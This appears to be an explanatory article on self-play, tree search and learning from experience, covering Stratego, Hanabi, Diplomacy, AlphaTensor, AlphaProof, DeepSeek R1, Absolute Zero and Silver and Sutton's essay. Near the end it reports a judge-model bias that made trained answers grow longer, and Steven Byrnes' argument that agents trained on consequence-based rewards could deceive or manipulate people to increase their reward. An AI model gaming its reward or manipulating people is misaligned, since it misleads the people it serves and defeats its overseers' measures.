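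Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Training made the winning side's moves more likely and the losing side's moves less likely. To prevent cycling, the team made large changes to the strategy early in training and small ones later.

A second network, the belief model, learned to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from how they had moved. Before each move in a match, Ataraxos samples plausible arrangements from this network instead of listing all 10⁶⁶ possibilities, plays out candidate moves in each, and chooses a move based on the results.

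Ataraxos beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer in a 20-game series, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. That score corresponds to a lead of about 300 Elo, although 20 games give only a rough estimate. According to the Ataraxos match archive, the program played a fixed strategy, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses from one game to the next. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion who had advised DeepMind on DeepNash, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos.

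Ataraxos's main training run used 16 GPUs for a week, and its belief model used four GPUs for four days. The total was about 3,100 GPU-hours, or roughly $6,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepNash trained on 1,024 of Google's chips for two to three months. According to the report that Slashdot quotes, the Ataraxos team estimated that such a run would cost $3 million to $4.5 million in 2025. Much of the saving came from a simulator that plays millions of moves a second on GPUs. Ataraxos also needed about 34 times fewer games than DeepNash.

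Ataraxos does not search during training. Sokota and colleagues describe self-play learning and test-time search as separate techniques, and the self-play rule reinforces winning moves without copying any search result. Training produced 163 million games in a week, or about 270 a second, and a search before every move would have multiplied the computation.

Ataraxos lacks AlphaZero's training loop, in which search improves the policy and the improved policy then improves the search. Its success is evidence that test-time search can work with an enormous number of hidden possibilities, which DeepMind had not managed in Stratego. The match against Niemeijer doesn't show how much of that success came from search and how much from better training. ReBeL and Student of Games are better evidence that search can also drive learning, but in games with far less hidden information.

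The same techniques produced a superhuman program for Barrage Stratego, a version with fewer pieces, and the strongest programs yet for the card games Hanabi and dou dizhu.

### Partners who follow other conventions

All the guarantees so far assume two players with opposed interests. In such games, two programs can learn different equilibrium strategies and each will still be safe against the other. When players share a goal, an equilibrium strategy may be useless with a partner who learned a different one. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, but a driver who keeps left is not safe among drivers who keep right.

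*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers. Two strangers each pick a lever and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine and scores 1 when paired with itself. Two programs from separate training runs will usually have settled on different levers, and together they score about 0.11 on average. The best choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, but ordinary self-play never picks it.

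Hu and colleagues' method, *other-play*, randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game, separately for each partner, during training. A convention such as "always choose the third lever" then fails, because one player's third lever may be the other's seventh.

Hanabi is a cooperative game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other limited hints about what to play. The five colours are interchangeable, so two players who learn together can agree that a hint of "blue" means "play your leftmost card", an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023). A partner from another run might use "red" or might not use the trick at all. Even in a miniature version of Hanabi, 30 self-play runs in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) produced incompatible conventions.

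*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares other-play with a newer method that trains a first-level agent to use no conventions at all. These are average scores in three-player Hanabi:

| Method | With copies of itself | With agents from other runs | With bots that imitate people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, first level | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

Other-play agents scored higher with independent partners than ordinary self-play agents did, but they still scored more than six points lower with partners from outside their own training group than with those inside it. Relabelling removes only the conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. Agents trained with off-belief learning score three points lower with copies of themselves, but lose almost nothing when paired with independent partners. Neither kind of agent does well with the human-like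 bots, whose conventions were absent from its training.

The other remedy is to supply the conventions. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), AI coding agents write Hanabi programs from a shared description of human players' conventions. The researchers judge each program by how well it scores when playing with other agents' programs, and they warn the agents that the program with the best self-play score may not be the best partner.

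### Diplomacy with human players

The board game Diplomacy mixes cooperation with competition. Seven players fight for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and they write their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, so players need each other's help to make much progress. In the *no-press* version, players cannot talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

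A program called DORA learned no-press Diplomacy from scratch in 2021, using a training loop much like AlphaZero's. It replaced MCTS, which is unsound when players move simultaneously, with a one-turn search for an equilibrium among orders that the policy network proposed. DORA became superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game it did very well among copies of itself but poorly against six human-like opponents. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that more computation would not fix this. Nothing in self-play leads a program to the conventions that people happen to use, just as a program that invented its own language would almost certainly not invent English.

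Starting from human games and then continuing with self-play helped, but the policy still drifted away from human play. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore kept the human influence in the search itself. They first trained a policy τ to imitate people, then had the search look for the policy π that maximises

$$\text{expected value of } \pi \;-\; \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \tau)$$

The penalty is similar to the one implicit in AlphaZero's search, but it measures the distance from human play instead of from the network's own prior. Suppose people choose order X 90% of the time and order Y 10%, and Y is worth 0.1 more. The search then chooses Y about 11% of the time with λ = 1, about 23% with λ = 0.1, and almost always with λ = 0.01.

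The program Diplodocus models players as having different values of λ, from high values for those who play much as people usually do to low values for those who pursue value more strictly. It chooses its own moves with a low λ, so it accounts for other players' human habits without copying people's mistakes. The same search generates the training data in self-play.

Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six anonymous people. The two versions had the highest average scores of all 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third by Elo. Diplodocus was not trained from scratch, and this tournament is good evidence that programs should not be trained from scratch for such a game.

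Extra players do not always cause this trouble. Self-play has reached a superhuman level in six-player poker, probably because the players gain little by cooperating. Still, nothing guarantees such results.

### Why AlphaStar used human games

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, also learned from human games. Its matches have two players with opposed interests, so it did not need to learn cooperation, and an equilibrium strategy would be safe against any opponent. But a good strategy was hard to find from scratch, because StarCraft has an enormous number of possible actions at each moment and a player who acts at random has almost no chance of building and using an army.

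Human games gave AlphaStar a sensible starting point. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, its penalty for straying from human play, like the one in Diplodocus, mainly helped it explore and reduced the experience it needed. Perolat and colleagues say that expert data and games against past versions of the program helped stabilise self-play, which tends to cycle in such games, but they criticise these remedies as hard to tune and lacking theoretical backing. AlphaStar could not search during play, so its network had to learn everything in advance.

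Later work has weakened the case for human data in games of this type. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for Generals.io, a much simpler real-time strategy game in which most of the map is hidden. It learned by self-play, without search, from a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. A running average of the network's weights played consistently better than the latest weights. Averaging the weights may help for the same reason that averaging strategies helps in CFR, although an average of weights is not an average of strategies.

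## Can problems outside games be handled the same way?

A program like AlphaZero can take on a problem outside games if someone first turns it into a game. The game needs a state that records progress toward a solution, a set of moves that change the state, and an automatic check of the result. It usually has one player, who tries to reach a solution in as few moves as possible.

Self-play gives an untrained program an equally weak opponent. Without an opponent, the program may fail every time and never receive a reward, as happened to MuZero in Montezuma's Revenge. Each program that applied AlphaZero's method outside board games needed some replacement for a well-matched opponent.

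### Multiplying matrices as a game

AlphaTensor, which DeepMind presented in 2022, looks for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications. For 2×2 matrices with entries a₁ to a₄ and b₁ to b₄, the school method is

$$c_1 = a_1b_1 + a_2b_3,\quad c_2 = a_1b_2 + a_2b_4,\quad c_3 = a_3b_1 + a_4b_3,\quad c_4 = a_3b_2 + a_4b_4$$

which takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying sums of entries and combining the results. The entries can themselves be blocks of a larger matrix, so the saving repeats at every level. Two 4×4 matrices need 7² = 49 multiplications instead of 64, and the work for very large n×n matrices grows as about n^2.81 instead of n³.

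*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for such algorithms into a game called TensorGame. For 2×2 matrices, the state is a 4×4×4 block with one cell for each combination of an entry a from the first matrix, an entry b from the second and an entry c from their product. A cell starts at 1 if the product ab is a term in c and at 0 otherwise, so eight cells start at 1.

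Each move is one multiplication in the algorithm. The player writes three lists of numbers, u, v and w, which determine which entries of the first matrix to add together, which entries of the second to add together, and which outputs receive the product. The program then subtracts uᵢ·vⱼ·wₖ from each cell (i, j, k). Once all the cells are 0, the moves form a correct algorithm, and no separate proof is needed.

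In the school method, each move clears one cell. Strassen's method includes the product of (a₁ + a₄) and (b₁ + b₄), which goes into c₁ and c₄. If played first, this move turns two 1s into 0s and six 0s into −1s, so the block has 12 nonzero cells instead of 8, yet six more moves clear it. A program that judged positions by counting nonzero cells would reject the move, which is a good reason to learn the value estimate.

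The rest resembles AlphaZero, with some changes:

- If each number in a move lies between −2 and 2, the 4×4 problem offers about 10³³ moves. AlphaTensor samples a few from its policy network, as Sampled MuZero does.
- Each move costs one point. A game that hits the move limit also loses an estimate of how many more moves the remaining cells would need, so failed games still get graded scores.
- The search uses an optimistic estimate of the final score instead of the average. A hundred bad games do no harm if the next one sets a record.
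- Each game starts from one of about 100,000 equivalent versions of the block, and a short solution to any of them will do.

The graded penalty replaces part of what an opponent provides, and made-up examples replace more. Finding the moves that clear a given block is very hard, but a program can easily pick random moves and add them up to get a block whose solution it already knows. Fawzi and colleagues generated 5 million such pairs and trained the network to predict the moves, while also training it on its own games. Training on both worked much better than training on either alone, even though random blocks have different properties from the ones for matrix multiplication.

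Strictly speaking, AlphaTensor learned only partly from scratch. AlphaZero got all its training targets from its own searches and games, while AlphaTensor also learned from examples that came with the answers. Fawzi and colleagues describe AlphaTensor as trained from scratch, and Google DeepMind (2022) wrote that it started without any knowledge of existing matrix multiplication algorithms. Both descriptions are fair in the sense that it wasn't taught human algorithms.

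After a week of training, with 1,600 processes playing games, AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, the first improvement on the 49 needed by Strassen's method. It works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, AlphaTensor cut the multiplications needed to multiply a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix from 80 to 76. Fawzi and colleagues combined its algorithms to improve the records for more than 70 matrix sizes.

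Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer improved one of those records, for 5×5 matrices modulo 2, in the same month. In 2025, AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs, found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

AlphaTensor did not come close to settling how the work grows for very large matrices. Its 47-multiplication algorithm gives an exponent of 2.778, while theorists had already reached about 2.37 by other methods. OpenAI answered the question in autumn 2026 with AI-generated proofs. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that a preprint of 2 October proved that 9/4 is achievable over the complex numbers, and that a 111-page preprint of 24 November proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4 over every field. Several mathematicians have re-proved the upper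 bound, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm. OpenAI also formalised the exponent in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The theorem gives a weak lower bound for the small matrices AlphaTensor worked on. It shows that multiplying two n×n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications, which for n = 4 means at least 12.

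### Sorting with fewer instructions

AlphaDev, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2023, builds short computer programs in the same way. The state is the program so far, along with the contents of the processor's memory after running it on test inputs. A move adds one machine instruction. AlphaDev gets a reward for each number the program puts in the right place, so a partly working program still earns some reward. It gets a further reward if the program is short or fast.

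AlphaDev sorted three numbers with 17 instructions instead of 18, and five numbers with 42 instead of 46. Its routines were added to a widely used C++ library. Within two months, the programmer Cassio Neri published a shorter and faster routine for three numbers. Ordinary search methods could also have found a saving of one instruction in a program this short, so AlphaDev is stronger evidence that the method works for programming than that the task required it.

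### AlphaProof and what it learned for itself

Proving a theorem in Lean is also a single-player game. The state lists what is known and the goals that remain to be proved, and a move is a *tactic*, a short text command that simplifies a goal or splits it into cases. Lean carries out the tactic or rejects it. When no goals remain, Lean's core checks the whole proof.

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, which is built around this game. A language model with 3 billion parameters proposes tactics and estimates how many steps are left, and a tree search based on PUCT tests the tactics. AlphaProof has no opponent, so unlike AlphaZero it never commits to a move and instead grows one tree until it finds a proof or reaches its search limit. If a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proving, the search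 concentrates on the part that looks hardest.

Very little of AlphaProof's training started from nothing:

| Stage | What the system learned from | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens (word pieces) of code and mathematics | mostly people |
| Fine-tuning | 300,000 pairs of a state and a tactic | human proofs in Lean's library |
| Problem statements | 80 million formal statements | about 1 million problems in ordinary language, translated by a Gemini language model |
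| Main training | proofs and disproofs found by search | its own experience, mixed with 10% human proofs |
| Training on one hard problem | proofs of hundreds of thousands of variants | its own experience, on variants mostly written by Gemini |

AlphaProof learned the language of mathematics, the syntax of Lean and its first guesses at useful tactics from people. From experience it learned which tactics actually lead to proofs and how far a state is from one. The problems' subject matter also came from people, but the translations into Lean did not need to be accurate, because a mistranslated problem is still a valid statement that the program can try to prove or disprove.

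AlphaProof also learns differently from AlphaZero. It discards failed attempts and trains on the tactics in the proofs it found, not on visit counts.

In place of an opponent, a component called the matchmaker chooses the problems. It favours new problems and those that the program solves only some of the time, gives more search to problems the program has failed to solve, and rarely picks those it has mastered. Translating the problems took about 100,000 TPU-days and the main training about 80,000.

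Hubert and colleagues do not report a run from random weights. Such a run would almost certainly have failed, because a random network produces strings that Lean rejects and so would never finish a proof.

After main training, AlphaProof solved far more problems than the fine-tuned model it started from, and more computation at test time increased the number further. The table shows the share of problems solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads (excluding geometry) and from the undergraduate Putnam competition.

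| Computation per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times longer added 10 or 11 points. Training on variants of the target problem then added about 15 more, using a thousand times as much compute as the longer search.

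At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Another system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts first translated the problems by hand, and AlphaProof then took two to three days on each one it solved. At the July 2025 Olympiad, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, writing their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

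### Why ordinary language is hard to search

Those models did not need Lean, but AlphaZero's loop is hard to run on ordinary text, mainly because text lacks most of what Lean provides.

Writing an answer in ordinary language has no short list of moves. If each token is a move, the search has tens of thousands of choices at each step and may need thousands of steps to finish an answer. If each sentence is a move, the choices are unlimited, and many of them mean the same thing. AlphaProof merges tactics that lead to the same state, but a program cannot reliably tell when two sentences are the same step, so the search splits its visits among equivalent sentences.

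A partial answer in text also has no exact score. Lean shows precisely which goals remain after each tactic, but half an argument in prose may contain an error that nobody notices until the end. Even a finished answer is hard to grade unless somebody already knows the solution, and a correct final number can come from bad reasoning.

The search therefore has to rely on the value estimate, which is learned from poor labels. Suppose 20 continuations each have a 50% chance of leading to a correct answer, and the estimates are typically off by 15 percentage points. The highest estimate will be around 78%, and the search will favour that continuation although it is no better than the others. In chess, the search eventually reaches positions that expose such an error, but in prose it mostly reaches more estimates that are just as unreliable.

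The Chinese company DeepSeek reported trying AlphaZero's training loop in its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1. It split answers into steps, searched over them with MCTS guided by a pretrained value model, and trained both the language model and the value model on the results. To keep the tree manageable, DeepSeek limited the number of continuations at each step, but the model then got stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train a value model accurate enough to judge single steps. DeepSeek concluded that MCTS can help at test time, but that using it to improve a model over repeated rounds, as AlphaZero does, remained an unsolved problem.

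A simpler method worked for DeepSeek. Its R1-Zero started from a pretrained model, wrote long answers without tree search, and received a reward when the final answer was right. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model learned to identify mistakes and try another approach within a single answer, which partly replaces tree search.

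Other groups have also improved language models with tree search. In *AlphaZero-like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained a value network for a small language model and used it to guide MCTS. The search improved results on several reasoning tasks, especially a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. That puzzle resembles a board game because it has few moves and its answers can be checked exactly.

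*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is harder to reconcile with DeepSeek's experience because it did run the loop, for four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter model improved from 58.8% to 90.0% on a standard set of competition problems, with search also used at test time. But the training used about 747,000 problems with known answers, and each step of a solution included Python code that had to run. Running the code filters out some bad steps early, which isn't possible when solutions are written only in prose.

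These results are compatible. Search helps a language model when something outside the model checks its steps, or when the model is weak enough that even a modest value estimate can improve on it. I know of no comparable demonstration that the full loop works on open-ended text. A tree search must also do better than using the same computation to generate more or longer answers.

### Models that set their own problems

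AlphaProof needed a million problems written by humans to practise on. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement by having one language model invent programming tasks and then solve them, while a Python interpreter checks both the tasks and the solutions.

Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might return the second-largest number in a list, with the input [3, 1, 2] and the output 2. The model may have to predict the output, find any input that produces 2, or write the program from some examples, with others held back to check it.

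The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer receives 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. If the solver solves a task in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives 0.75. This keeps the tasks hard but possible, much as an equal opponent does in self-play, although here the two roles cooperate.

Zhao and colleagues supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged. The table compares the average scores of the main model and the best earlier model trained on human problems. The main model has 7 billion parameters and starts from a version of Alibaba's Qwen pretrained on code.

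| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| After Absolute Zero training | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Best earlier model, 57,000 human problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |

The gain in mathematics is striking because the model practised only on code. However, several models trained on human mathematics problems scored higher in mathematics, up to 45.8. With Llama as the starting model, training on human problems also gave a higher overall score than Absolute Zero, 20.5 compared with 19.2.

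"Zero data" means no outside tasks during this stage. The starting model had already been trained on a huge amount of human code and mathematics, which seems to matter a great deal. Larger models gained more from self-play, with code models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improving by 5.7, about 10 and about 13 points. Some of this gain may come from bringing out abilities the models already had from pretraining, and the experiment cannot separate that from learning new ones.

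Related systems have no interpreter to check answers exactly. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), R-Zero generates mathematics questions and rewards the ones its solver is uncertain about, and Agent0 adds tool use. Both treat the solver's most common answer as correct, so if a model makes the same mistake in most of its attempts, training reinforces the mistake.

Outside games, self-play on tasks the system invents for itself often breaks down. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) describes fast early gains followed by collapse after a few rounds, as the invented tasks become trivial or impossible. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) treats collapse as the default outcome when either task filtering or reward grounding fails. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites a finding that the filter matters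 more for stability than the reward design.

*SCOPE* (2026) shows what can go wrong when a model is the judge. Its training tasks come from documents, and a fixed copy of the starting model writes the marking scheme and scores the answers. Without filters, the task-setter wrote generic tasks unrelated to the documents. Without a length limit, the answers kept growing because the judge tended to favour longer ones. AlphaZero has no such judging bias, because the rules of Go determine who wins.

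### The case for experience alone

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, nevertheless thinks that systems should move away from human data. He made the argument in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, with Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They write that human text is limited, and that most of the best text in fields such as mathematics and science has already been used for training. They also argue that a system that imitates people cannot easily discover what people don't know, while the supply of experience keeps growing as the system improves.

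They also object to training on human ratings. A person who judges a plan before anyone has tried it will mark down a good idea they fail to recognise, so the system cannot surpass the rater's understanding. AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol is the obvious supporting example. They prefer rewards based on consequences, such as a user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant.

Their leading example outside games, AlphaProof, supports only part of the argument. By learning from experience, it went far beyond the human proofs it had learned from, but it needed pretraining on human text before it could learn this way.

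Silver's London company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting on the stronger version. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Computer Weekly, 2026) calls the company "anti-LLM" (opposed to large language models) and says it wants to build reinforcement-learning "superlearners". The company had no product when it chose Google Cloud as its infrastructure partner in June 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it was worth $5 billion and had named six more "cofounders" (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*).

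Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, who have started a separate company called Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning while it acts. All of AlphaZero's experience was synthetic in this sense. If they are right, we can infer little about learning in the world from its success in a perfect simulator.

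Rewards are another weak point. Heart rate is easy to measure but only a stand-in for health, and an agent that learns well will find unwanted ways to improve the number. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2025 that Silver and Sutton's essay leaves this problem unsolved, and that the rewards they suggest would produce agents willing to deceive or manipulate people when doing so increases their reward.

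The most relevant published result comes from Silver's time at DeepMind, where he worked with Junhyuk Oh, now an Ineffable cofounder, and others. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) describes a system that discovers its own learning rule from the experience of many agents. The rule beat the best human-designed ones on the standard set of Atari games and also did well on tasks not used to discover it. All the games and tasks were simulated environments that came with a score.
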